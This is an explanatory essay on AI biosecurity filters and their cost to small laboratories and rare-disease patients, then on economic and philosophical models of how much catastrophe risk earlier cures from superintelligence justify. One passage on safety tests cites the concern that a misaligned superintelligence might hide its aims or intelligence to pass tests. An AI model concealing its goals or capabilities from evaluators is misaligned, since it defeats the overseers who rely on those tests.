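In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that a new model would help a novice make a far more destructive weapon. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know the model was dangerous. By August 2026, the company was more definite, saying that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning abilities the person could not get elsewhere. It had also begun to worry about well-funded, skilled attackers, which is one reason it blocked much more than before.

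In tests outside the laboratory, novices with AI models have done about four times as well on tasks relevant to biosecurity as novices with only the internet. Results from laboratory experiments are more mixed, and making a weapon takes practical work that advice alone can't replace. Wintermute and colleagues point out that other barriers remain, such as checks on DNA orders and oversight by research institutions. But Anthropic argues that materials and equipment are getting easier to obtain, so a lack of know-how now stops more of the people who would otherwise try.

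The US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, as Anthropic quotes it, warns that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats" and says that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. This is evidence that some people want such weapons, but it does not measure how much a chatbot would help them. A state programme already employs experts, so it may gain less from AI than an amateur would.

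Outsiders can't fully check Anthropic's findings, because publishing the details could help an attacker. The company might also gain from making its product sound powerful. But it loses customers by blocking biologists, who work in a field where it says AI can do the most good, so its caution is probably sincere. The evidence justifies some protection on the most capable models, but it doesn't show that a filter has to cover nearly all of biology.

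### Who pays for each kind of safeguard

Developers can block a topic for everyone, block particular users whose behaviour looks suspicious, withhold the model entirely, or give fuller access to people they have vetted. Most developers combine several of these.

| Safeguard | Who bears most of the cost | How a small laboratory or patient group fares |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking by topic | Everyone who works on that topic | Badly if it needs the topic, since it has few specialists to do the work instead |
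| Blocking by user | People wrongly suspected, and the public if the company spots an attacker too late | Well, unless it comes under suspicion and has no large institution to vouch for it |
| Delayed release | All users, including those with no interest in biology | It waits as long as everyone else |
| Vetted access | Researchers who fail the checks or wait for an answer | Well if a recognised scientist leads it, badly if not |

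Anthropic blocked biology in Fable 5 because finishing the safeguards first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone. Biologists were no worse off than they would have been with a delay, since they could use Opus in either case, and everyone else got the model sooner. That is a good argument for a broad filter at launch, but it gets weaker the longer the filter stays in place.

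The safeguards did not affect all drug designers equally. Outside biologists had to use weaker models, while Anthropic's own protein designers used Mythos 5, which Anthropic said sped up parts of their work about tenfold. They found strong drug candidates for nine of 14 targets. NTI notes that Anthropic has also bought Coefficient Bio, a drug-discovery start-up. A company that decides which scientists may use its best model, and also looks for drugs itself, has a conflict of interest even if its safety reasons are good.

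Blocking users who misuse a model lets honest researchers start at once, but the company has to monitor what they do. Anthropic keeps all conversations with its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, partly to detect attacks that unfold over many requests. A hospital with confidential patient records may not be able to accept this retention, and a small hospital may lack the staff to arrange an alternative.

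Vetting suits big organisations best. OpenAI offers its less restricted models to select institutions that have service agreements with it, and reviews their biosafety and security controls. Anthropic described similar checks in 2025, when its staff manually reviewed each applicant's legitimacy and information security. A large drug company has staff who can handle these checks, while a four-person laboratory might lose weeks of research time to them.

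Governments can also cut off vetted users. Anthropic had to suspend Mythos 5 for a time in 2026. After export controls ended, the company restored access to a set of American organisations with the US government's approval. A laboratory in São Paulo that had passed every safety check could still have had to wait.

Suppose that parents of children with a rare inherited disease set up a small foundation. They want to collect case reports, build a patient registry and eventually pay for a gene therapy. Most AI models will help with the first two. The gene therapy will probably need an adeno-associated virus (AAV), the kind of virus that worries Anthropic, so the foundation would run into the filters just when it most needed expert help. Anthropic offers scientists a free plan, but only a lead researcher at a university or nonprofit research institution can apply. The parents would do best to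 work with a university laboratory that qualifies.

Anthropic (2026) offered rare-disease researchers and young biotech companies up to $50,000 of free use of its Opus-class models over six months. Recipients may be exempt from the biology filters if their project needs it. The Violet Research Institute, a small nonprofit that studies extremely rare genetic diseases, already uses Claude to analyse experiments and draft documents for regulators. But applications for the grants closed after two weeks, and families whose children are diagnosed later will need a permanent way to get this kind of access.

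### Has any treatment come later?

There is no published measurement of whether or how much safeguards slow medical research, so any figure is a rough estimate. Suppose a laboratory began a six-month design project when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and that the unfiltered model would have made the work ten times faster. With that model, the laboratory would have finished in under three weeks. If it had instead worked without AI until it got Mythos in November, it would have finished about four and a half months later.

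That delay is close to the worst case for a laboratory that passed the checks, because it could have used Opus in the meantime and would probably have lost less time. For an ordinary drug, the delay is a small part of the nearly ten years from laboratory to market, and patients might not notice it if the drug then had to wait for a trial site. A laboratory that never gets access could lose far more.

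The same few months matter much more for a treatment made for one patient. Anthropic says getting from a genetic diagnosis to such a treatment now takes one to two years, and a baby with a fast-moving disease may not live that long. Much of that time is spent waiting for a manufacturing slot, running safety studies one after another and preparing thousands of pages of paperwork. AI can help with the paperwork, which contains little that filters are designed to block.

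AI companies could measure how much their safeguards delay research. If more laboratories pass the checks for vetted access than a company can admit at once, it could choose at random which to admit first. It could then compare how long those laboratories and the ones still waiting take to get a candidate treatment ready for animal tests.

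## How much risk of catastrophe would earlier cures justify?

Slowing frontier AI could delay every cure that depends on it, whereas a filter on biology questions may delay one laboratory by a few months. People who support a slowdown accept that delay because they fear a catastrophe that would kill the patients along with everyone else. Philosophers and economists have estimated how likely the catastrophe would have to be to outweigh the cures. Their answers range from 0.28% to 97%, mostly because they make different assumptions about how long people would live if all went well and how much a year of life is worth.

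### The comparison with surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to a dangerous heart operation. Without surgery, the patient will probably die within months. Surgery could kill him, but if it succeeds, he gains many years of better health. Some critics of AI companies prefer a comparison with Russian roulette, which people can safely refuse to play. Bostrom answers that nobody is safe now, because without superintelligence almost everyone alive today will die within decades.

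The paper counts only people who are already alive, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. On an impersonal view, people who may exist in the future count too, so extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now living.

In the simplest version of the model, the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never. Launching raises the quality-adjusted years that a living person can expect if:

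*risk of catastrophe < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)*

Here a catastrophe means that everyone dies at once. If the annual risk of death stays constant, a person's average remaining life in years is 1 divided by that risk. Bostrom sets the annual risk without superintelligence, *m0*, at 0.025, which gives the average person 40 more years. He sets the annual risk after a successful launch, *m1*, at about 0.0007, the risk for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, which gives about 1,400 years. Quality of life is *q0* before the launch and *q1* after it.

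If the quality of life stays the same, the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. At that risk, a person has a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, an average of 42 years, slightly more than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

The paper's 97% figure applies only if waiting is not an option. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an indefinite worldwide ban on advanced AI, seem to want superintelligence eventually. For most people who want a slowdown, the choice is between launching now and launching later with less risk.

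### Launching later

Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but some people die before the launch. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is *p* and safety work reduces it at a rate *k*. People die of other causes at a rate *m*, and each person who dies loses a 1 − *p* chance of surviving the launch. Each further moment of waiting therefore costs *m* × (1 − *p*) and gains *k* × *p*. These are equal when:

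*p = m / (m + k)*

It is better to wait if the risk is higher than this, and to launch if it is lower. This simplified rule ignores the value of the years people live before the launch. The exact threshold, from the paper's first appendix, is (*m0* − *m1*) / (*m0* + *k*). The two thresholds are almost the same when success would mean a 1,400-year life. The table assumes *k* is 0.1, which means safety work removes about a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

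| Person | Rate of dying (*m*) | Launch when risk falls to: simplified rule | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person alive today | 0.025 | 20% | 19% |
| Patient with IPF | 0.16 | 62% | 61% |
| Patient with a median survival of one year | 0.69 | 87% | 87% |

(A rate of 0.69 means a 50% chance of dying within a year, because the rate applies to fewer and fewer survivors.)

The average person would accept a 97% risk of catastrophe if the choice were between launching now and never launching, but if a later launch is possible, they should wait when the risk is above 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is nine and a half years, during which about a fifth of the people now alive would die. A patient with a median survival of one year would do better with an immediate launch. These figures reflect only what is best for each person individually, although a launch would expose everyone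 to the risk.

Slower safety progress can shorten the best wait. If the risk starts at 50% and *k*, the rate of progress, is 1, researchers remove most of the danger quickly and the best wait is three years. If *k* is 0.01, waiting achieves so little that launching at once is best for the average person, despite the 50% risk. Bostrom points out this pattern and says that only an extremely high risk with almost no progress would justify never launching. Accepting such a gamble makes sense for people who care only about those now alive, all of whom will otherwise die of something else, but slow progress is a reason to wait longer for anyone who also cares about later generations.

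### Cures or an end to ageing?

People would have to stop ageing to live for 1,400 years on average, and curing particular diseases, however many, would not achieve that. Someone cured of cancer at 75 still has an ageing heart and brain. The table shows how much the answer depends on this assumption, again with *k* at 0.1 and quality of life unchanged.

| Years that success adds to the average person's life | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Risk at which to launch, if waiting is possible |
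|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 40 | 50% | 10% |
| 1,360 | 97% | 19% |

Eliminating one major disease would plausibly add three years to life expectancy, since most of the people spared would later die of another. So even a correct forecast that AI will cure cancer justifies far less risk than the figures people quote from this paper. Bostrom considers 1,400 years a cautious estimate because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. That would be reasonable if rejuvenation worked, but nobody has yet rejuvenated a person.

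A cure for one disease is worth much more to someone who has it. A patient with a median survival of one year lives about 1.4 years on average, so under the now-or-never rule, a cure that gave them 20 years would justify a risk of up to 93%. But healthy people would run the same risk for almost no benefit.

The model also assumes that death rates fall on the day of launch. If treatments took ten years to reach patients, as new drugs do now, only about one in a thousand people with a median survival of one year would live to get them. Their launch point would drop from 87% to about 42%. It stays that high only because the one survivor in a thousand then lives for 1,400 years, which few patients would consider a good reason to accept a 42% chance of immediate death.

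### Discounting, risk aversion and other changes

Bostrom deals with part of this problem by discounting future years, usually by 3% a year, so a year of life about 23 years from now counts half as much as this year. He also tries assuming that life after the launch is twice as good, and then adds risk aversion by making each extra year worth a little less than the one before. The table applies his formulas to a risk that starts at 50%, with *k* at 0.1.

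| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts the same | 97% | 9.5 years | 19% |
| 3% discount | 44% | 11.6 years | 16% |
| 3% discount, life twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 26% |
| 3% discount, life twice as good, risk aversion | 61% | 8.5 years | 21% |

An ordinary discount rate more than halves the 97% limit, because it gives the later centuries of a very long life almost no value today. It changes the best length of wait much less, so the timing results are more robust than the 97% figure. They still depend on guesses about the risk and how fast it falls.

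The risk aversion in the last row is mild. It comes from health economics studies and implies that a person would accept a 40% chance of dying immediately to double the years they have left. Many people would surely refuse. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom similarly writes in his own paper that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years.

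If medicine lowered death rates without superintelligence, fewer people would die during the wait for it. Suppose better treatments halved death rates from the start. If the initial risk of catastrophe were 50%, the best wait with no discounting would rise from 9.5 years to 15.6. In a stronger example from Bostrom, it might make sense to launch 50 years from now if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. He doubts that such gains will come quickly, because trials take so long. Still, drugs from specialised AI, or faster trials, would weaken the case for rushing to superintelligence. Death rates could also rise if AI systems just short of superintelligence made wars or engineered diseases more likely, and that would favour a shorter wait.

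**Safety tests.** In another version, developers do not know how dangerous their system is. Its risk starts at one of seven levels, from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Just before the first test, the average risk across the seven possibilities is 40%. The developers should lower their estimate to 24% if the system passes and raise it to 64% if it fails.

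With tests like these, developers do better to act on the results than to fix a launch date in advance. They launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing. The benefit depends on their willingness to stop after a bad result and on the tests being accurate. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with people's, might hide its aims or its intelligence. A very dangerous system could then pass more often than the model assumes.

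A pause at the end of development would come when Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest, just after the system first exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. Progress would slow once they had solved the easier problems.

To see why this favours a short pause, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% when the system is ready. Researchers cut it by almost two-thirds in six months and halve it over the following year. After that, they cut the remaining risk by only a tenth each year. The best pause for an average person is 18 months. About 4% of the people now alive would die during it, but the risk would fall from 20% to under 4%. A longer pause would cause more deaths than it prevented. These numbers are invented, but the best pause in Bostrom's own scenarios, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often between a few months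 and a few years.

Even an 18-month pause would be worse for some patients than an immediate launch. Someone with a median survival of one year would have about a 65% chance of dying during the pause, compared with a 20% chance of dying in an immediate launch. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off would favour earlier launch dates for this kind of reason.

The plan also requires developers to stop at the stage when they have the most to lose by stopping. A company can pause on its own only while its lead over its rivals lasts, and Bostrom estimates that current leads are a few months. An 18-month pause would therefore need an agreement between companies or governments. Without such an agreement, rushing to that stage would bring the danger forward and leave little time to reduce it.

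### What economists get

Jones (2023) begins *The A.I. Dilemma* with a model in which the benefit of AI is higher income. Each year of using advanced AI makes people 10% richer but carries a 1% risk of human extinction. In this model, society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a person's annual consumption, because at that point a 1% risk of death cancels out a 10% gain. For Americans today, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio is about six, below the threshold of ten.

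People value their lives more as they get richer. How fast that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. At a 1% yearly risk of extinction, if risk aversion is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If risk aversion is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not start at all in either case.

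Jones then considers a one-time risk of catastrophe when AI is launched, after which growth rises from 2% to 10% a year. The highest acceptable risk is 4.9% with risk aversion of 2, and 1.9% with risk aversion of 3. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, these limits rise to 29% and 26.5%. Even infinite wealth has a smaller effect, raising the limit with risk aversion of 2 from 4.9% to only 7.1%.

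Longer life matters so much because rich people already have most of what money can buy, but they still die. In slides from the talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) remarks that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television. In his model, only a person's total risk of dying matters, whether the cause is cancer or AI.

Most of the increase can be checked by hand. In the second model, the future loses value at 2% a year, 1% from deaths and 1% from discounting. Halving the death rate reduces the total to 1.5%. The future is then worth 1/0.015 instead of 1/0.02, a third more, which justifies a risk of up to 1 − 0.015/0.02, or 25%. This is Bostrom's now-or-never rule with discounting added, and it has the same weakness of leaving out the option to wait for a safer launch. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until safety work can no longer reduce the risk.

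*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) gives a far lower limit for a planner who acts for humanity as a whole. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. If AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and risk aversion is 1.5, the planner should accept a risk of at most 0.28%. The limit rises to 45% if risk aversion is 1 and falls to about 0.001% if it is 2.

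These limits leave out any benefit from longer lives. Growiec and Prettner concede that AI might make people safer in other ways, but say the danger from AI is several orders of magnitude greater than the danger it could remove. They are comparing AI with other threats to the whole of humanity, such as asteroids and engineered plagues. Ordinary disease will never wipe out humanity, but it kills tens of millions of people a year. Cures would prevent those deaths, so their answer does not address Jones's point.

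The 0.28% also depends on a very high value of life. The published tables imply that a year of life in this model is worth about 430 times a person's annual consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. If it were worth six times, the same model would give a limit of about 16%, even with no medical benefit.

| | Bostrom | Jones | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts | People now alive | People now alive and those born later | Humanity as a whole |
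| What success brings | Lives of 1,400 years | 10% growth and, in one version, half the death rate | 30% growth |
| When disaster can strike | At the launch | At the launch, or in each year of use | At the launch or later |
| Highest acceptable risk | 97% now or never; about 19% if waiting is possible and *k* is 0.1 | 4.9% without longer lives, 29% with them (risk aversion of 2) | 0.28% (risk aversion of 1.5) |

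Growiec and Prettner add a danger that the surgery comparison leaves out. A patient who survives an operation is past the main danger, but an AI that starts out safe could go wrong decades later, as it changes or people discover they gave it the wrong goals. If a successful launch still left a 1% risk of catastrophe every year, the average life after it would be about 93 years instead of 1,400. Bostrom's now-or-never limit would fall from 97% to 57%, and the launch point for an average person from 19% to 11%.

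Spending more on safety could reduce both the danger and the delay. In the timing model, if the risk starts at 50%, doubling the rate at which it falls (*k*) from 0.1 to 0.2 shortens the best wait from 9.5 years to 7.7 and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to 11%. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, at the values of life that US officials use. If the danger were spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of national income a year, depending on how effectively the spending reduced the risk. In most of the cases that Jones considers, at least 1% a year is justified, even without counting future generations. Patients who want AI soon and people who fear it could both support such spending.

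### Is adding up years of life the right method?

Suppose a machine would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years per person, more than the 40 they would otherwise have, so anyone who judges only by average years should switch it on. Almost everyone would call that monstrous, but the 97% limit comes from the same calculation.

The objection is mainly that nobody may take such a gamble with other people's lives, however good the odds look on average. A defender can reply that in a launch everyone faces the same odds and nobody is sacrificed for anyone else. But if a lottery chose the survivors, everyone would also face the same odds, and switching on the machine would still seem wrong. The calculation can show that a person would have reason to accept a risk, but not that someone else may impose it.

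The launch also looks worse than the machine because a failed launch leaves nobody, while the machine leaves survivors who can rebuild. Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people feel extinction is worse, and he says counting it as worse could lead to more cautious limits.

The models also treat death as the worst possible outcome. If one failed launch in ten kept people alive for 1,400 years in misery as bad as the hoped-for life is good, the now-or-never limit would fall from 97% to 88%. But Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence could also leave many people alive and well, which would raise the limit.

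Häggström objects that the surgery paper ignores what people want, since they may care about their grandchildren or about humanity continuing, as well as their own survival. Bostrom does consider love for relatives. An old man might accept a later launch for his granddaughter's sake, but she might want an earlier one for his, and Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That is a fair answer about people now alive, but it doesn't cover a wish for humanity to have a future. If safety work is making progress, an early launch could only put that future at greater risk. Häggström also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he is right that the paper never mentions consent.

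### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom himself made the best-known case for putting future people first. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that humanity could settle other galaxies and support vast numbers of lives, so each year of delay in developing the technology loses a great many of those lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of ten million years would lose at most about 1% of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

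The simplified timing rule gives a similar result if *m* stands for the yearly risk that something other than AI destroys humanity. Suppose that risk is 0.1%, which is higher than Growiec and Prettner's discussion suggests. With *k* at 0.1, the right time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%. If the AI risk starts at 50%, the fall takes 39 years, during which more than 60% of the people now alive would die. On the person-affecting view, the wait was nine and a half years given the same facts.

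An impersonal view does not always favour delay. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases. Delay tends to make humanity safer only if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks to human survival combined. If those other risks came to 1% a year, the launch point would rise from 1% to 9%.

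Jones finds that, with risk aversion of 2 and AI that brings unlimited wealth, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does nothing for health. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer. The 91% figure holds only if turning down AI now means nobody ever gets the longer lives. If people could launch a safer AI 20 years later, future generations would lose almost nothing by waiting, and most of the loss would fall on people who are old or ill today.

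Most people probably hold a mix of the two views. They care more about a neighbour with cancer than about someone who might be born in 3026, but they would still think it terrible if humanity ended. If *k* is 0.1 and success brings lives of 1,400 years, they would want to launch at a risk somewhere between 1% and 19%. If success brings only cures for some diseases, even the 19% falls to a few per cent.

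### Nobody knows the risk

All these calculations depend on an estimate of the risk, and experts disagree widely about it. Growiec and Prettner collect published guesses from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95%, by Yudkowsky. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, says about 50%, and Amodei says 10% to 25%. For an average person with *k* at 0.1, the best choice is to launch as soon as possible under LeCun's figure, wait nine and a half years under Hinton's, or wait about sixteen under Yudkowsky's. The best wait depends just as much on *k*, which nobody has measured either.

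If the choice were now or never, a person could average the different guesses about the risk. Someone who thought the risk equally likely to be 1% or 99% would treat it as 50%. When waiting is possible, the disagreement is a reason to wait a while and run tests, because a launch cannot be undone and a delay can end as soon as the results look good.

Bostrom says that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody can just choose a launch date, and an attempt to slow AI could go wrong. It might push the work towards less careful developers, let computing power build up so that progress jumps when the pause ends, or become permanent. A badly managed rush could go wrong too, but the paper lists far fewer of the ways that could happen.

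Häggström thinks the disclaimer lets Bostrom publish a case for speed without taking responsibility for it, and fears how policymakers will use the paper. The title and abstract do state that it covers only people now alive. But the comparison with surgery is easier to remember than the formulas, which support more caution. If the risk today were 50% and safety work removed a tenth of it each year, the formulas imply that a delay of most of a decade would be best for the average person.

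## Who may accept the risk, and what do patients want?

The surgery comparison helps one person decide what to risk, but launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk. Häggström thinks the world's population should consent first, and nobody has asked them.

### One operation, eight billion patients

A woman who agrees to heart surgery takes the risk for her own benefit. She hears the surgeon's estimate of the odds and can refuse, and if the operation fails, only she dies. A failed launch of superintelligence would also kill other people, most of whom were not ill and none of whom had been asked.

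Bostrom is right that refusing the operation isn't safe, because people go on dying of disease, and a dying person can reasonably want superintelligence launched sooner than others do. Still, a patient's consent covers only the risk to that patient. The retired teacher with IPF may decide that rentosertib is worth the danger to her, which is the idea behind right-to-try laws, but she can't accept the risk of superintelligence on behalf of her neighbour's children.

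Supporters of speed reply that the people who die waiting, about 170,000 a day or 62 million a year, did not consent to the delay either. The reply is correct, but the lack of unanimous consent can't settle the matter for either side. If everyone affected had a veto, some would veto the launch and others the delay, yet one of the two has to happen.

But the two choices are still not equal. More than 99% of the people alive today will be alive after a year's delay and can then accept or refuse a launch, whereas nobody could do so after a failed launch. For the people who die during the delay, waiting is just as final, so the size of the risk matters as well as who agreed to it. If a year of waiting lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would prevent about 82 million expected deaths among people now alive, more than the 62 million who would die during that year. If it lowered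 the risk by half a point, the deaths during that year would outnumber the expected deaths it prevented. Both comparisons generously assume that an immediate launch would have saved all 62 million.

Doctors face a smaller version of this problem when they want to test a treatment on a patient whose heart has stopped. Since 1996, US rules have let researchers enrol such patients in trials without consent, but only if their lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the patients themselves might benefit. Researchers must also consult the local community, announce their plans and appoint an independent committee to monitor the results. Many people with a terminal illness would meet the conditions about danger and benefit, but an AI launch would also put at risk people who would not, such as healthy eight-year-olds. AI companies could still consult the public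 and appoint an independent committee.

Matthew Barnett favours faster AI for the sake of people alive today. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, he argues that if AI systems replaced humanity, they could still spread through the universe. This would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but intelligent life would have a future. If he is right, the interests of the living should decide the matter. But that makes consent more important, because everyone whose interests are at stake already exists, and all except young children could be asked.

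Societies do impose some risks without asking each person. Airliners fly over houses, and very occasionally one crashes. Most people tolerate this because the risk is tiny and regulators work to keep it that way. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) looks for a comparable standard for AI, starting with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. Engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman thought the risk was about one in 100.

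The paper argues that AI needs a much stricter safety standard than a shuttle because a failure could kill everyone, and that no institution yet exists to judge the risk. It calls the losses from caution tiny by comparison, which is harder to defend when the losses are 62 million deaths a year rather than profits. The *Challenger* figures are more useful as a warning about informed consent. An astronaut who trusted the managers would have accepted a risk a thousand times greater than they realised. Expert guesses about the risk from AI differ even more widely, so the public would be voting on a launch without anyone knowing the odds.

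People might also refuse for reasons unrelated to the number of deaths. Teslo (2026) argues in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* that the public fears losing its agency and sense of purpose, and that a cure for cancer would not remove those fears. Teslo campaigns for faster clinical trials, so indifference to patients can't explain this view.

### Should the sick and old count for more?

The best launch date for an average person would be too late for many sick people and too early for most healthy ones. Bostrom thinks fairness favours the sick and the old. Many people believe a benefit matters more morally when it goes to someone who is badly off. The sick and old have few years to lose if a launch fails, and they can't wait for better odds.

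Bostrom applies the same reasoning to the poor. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in remaining life expectancy is smaller because people in poor countries are younger on average, but Bostrom says it does not disappear.

Old people are clearly worse off if the measure is years left to live, but an 80-year-old has already had most of a long life. Under the "fair innings" view, associated with the philosopher John Harris and the economist Alan Williams, everyone has a claim to a normal lifespan, and people who would otherwise miss it should come first.

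The table compares three people. It assumes that the person with ALS would live another three years on average, and the person with cancer another year. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if the launch happens now and 10% if it happens in five years. A successful launch saves everyone still alive.

| | 30-year-old with ALS | 80-year-old with cancer | Healthy 8-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely age at death without a launch | 33 | 81 | About 85 |
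| Claim based on years left | Strong | Strongest | Weak |
| Claim based on fair innings | Strongest | Weak | Weak, unless a launch threatens the child's life |
| Chance of being saved by a launch now | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of being saved by a launch in five years | 17% | Under 1% | 90% |

Both ideas of fairness favour the person with ALS, who has little time left and has missed most of a normal life. They conflict over the 80-year-old. The child does better if everyone waits, and would lose about 77 years if a launch failed. So a fair-innings rule can't simply favour speed for the sake of young patients, because a failed launch would also deprive every healthy child of a normal lifespan.

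The number of people on each side also matters. About 310 million people would die during a five-year wait, and each would lose an 80% chance of being saved. Waiting would raise the other 7.9 billion people's chances by ten percentage points each. If everyone counts equally, an immediate launch saves about 250 million expected lives among those who can't wait, and waiting saves about 790 million among everyone else. An immediate launch is the better choice only if each person who would die waiting counts more than three times as much as anyone else.

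Some people would accept a weighting like that, but under a fair-innings view it would not apply to a large share of the 310 million, because they are already old. If five years of safety work cut the risk only from 20% to 17%, the immediate launch would be slightly better without any extra weight.

Bostrom has a good argument against judging claims to treatment by how long someone has already lived. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic disease. Both will die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim. But this barely weakens the fair innings view, which also gives them equal claims because both would die at the same age.

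Comparing whole lives can even slightly favour the old. Bostrom notes that in rich countries, people now aged about 80 probably have the shortest total life expectancy, because children will benefit from decades of medical progress. But that difference is small compared with the roughly 50 years that a 30-year-old with ALS stands to lose.

Bostrom also considers a "full cup" view, on which years after about 70 add little to a life. He accepts that this view would make the best launch date significantly later, but he rejects it. He thinks people undervalue late years because illness and loneliness often spoil them, and a superintelligence that restored youthful health would remove that reason. The view also gives odd results for people near 70. The teacher is 68, so her claim to more life would shrink sharply in two years, just as her disease got worse.

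His answer depends on rejuvenation, though. The fair innings argument would be much stronger if superintelligence only cured cancer, because the 80-year-old would get some more years of ordinary old age, while the child would have faced the same risk of extinction.

The child can't consent, and the parents' consent would not normally be enough. In US medical research, a study that poses more than a small risk to children must usually offer them a direct benefit, with a balance of risk and benefit at least as good as that of the alternatives. A healthy child could benefit enormously from a successful launch, but a later and safer one would offer nearly the same benefit. By that standard, waiting is better for this child as long as safety work is making progress.

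### What patients accept for themselves

Patients often accept odds that healthy people would refuse. In *Attitudes to chemotherapy* (1990), Slevin and colleagues asked 100 British patients with newly diagnosed cancer about an imaginary treatment with severe side effects. Of the patients, 53% would accept it for a 1% chance of a cure, compared with 19% of a matched group without cancer. For three more months of life, the figures were 42% and 10%. Most doctors and nurses in the study answered much more like the healthy group than the patients.

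People who have had chemotherapy may be harder to persuade. Silvestri, Pritchard and Welch (1998), in *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, interviewed 81 patients who had already had it. Only 22% would choose it for three extra months of life, but 68% would choose it if it substantially relieved their symptoms without extending their lives. When side effects were severe, the typical patient wanted at least nine more months. Some would have accepted mild side effects for one extra week of life, while others would have refused chemotherapy even for two more years.

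In *How Cancer Patients Value Hope* (2012), Lakdawalla, Romley and colleagues asked cancer patients to choose between a treatment with fairly predictable results and a gamble that offered a chance of much longer survival but also a risk of dying sooner. Average survival was similar. For example, one treatment might give every patient two years, while the other gave half of them six months and the other half three and a half years. Of the patients surveyed, 77% preferred the gamble. This fits Bostrom's view that patients would take chances for a long life, and suggests that some are less cautious than the risk-averse version of his model assumes.

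Very old patients can be much less willing to trade time for better health. In 1998, Tsevat and colleagues published interviews with 414 hospital patients aged 80 or over. The researchers asked how much of a remaining year each patient would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. Bostrom reports that more than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who would decide for these patients if they became too ill tended to underestimate this reluctance. When asked again a year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

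Bostrom reasonably cites the study as evidence that late years are valuable, but it also weakens the claim that the old have little to lose. Someone who won't give up five weeks for perfect health might not want to risk the whole year on an AI launch. This is uncertain, because the patients were considering a sure loss of time, not a gamble. Both this study and the British one show that other people are poor judges of what patients want, so healthy people on either side of the AI debate should be careful about speaking for the dying.

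In surveys about medical AI, people express both support and distrust. Busch and colleagues surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025). About 58% had a positive view of AI in health care. But 73% wanted doctors to lead decisions, and 70% wanted AI that could explain its results, even if this made it slightly less accurate.

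Among patients in very poor health, 29% had negative views of medical AI, compared with 5% of those in very good health. Only 199 patients were in very poor health, and the researchers collected the answers in 2023, when models were far weaker. Still, the result counts against the assumption that the people with the most to gain from medical AI are the keenest on it.

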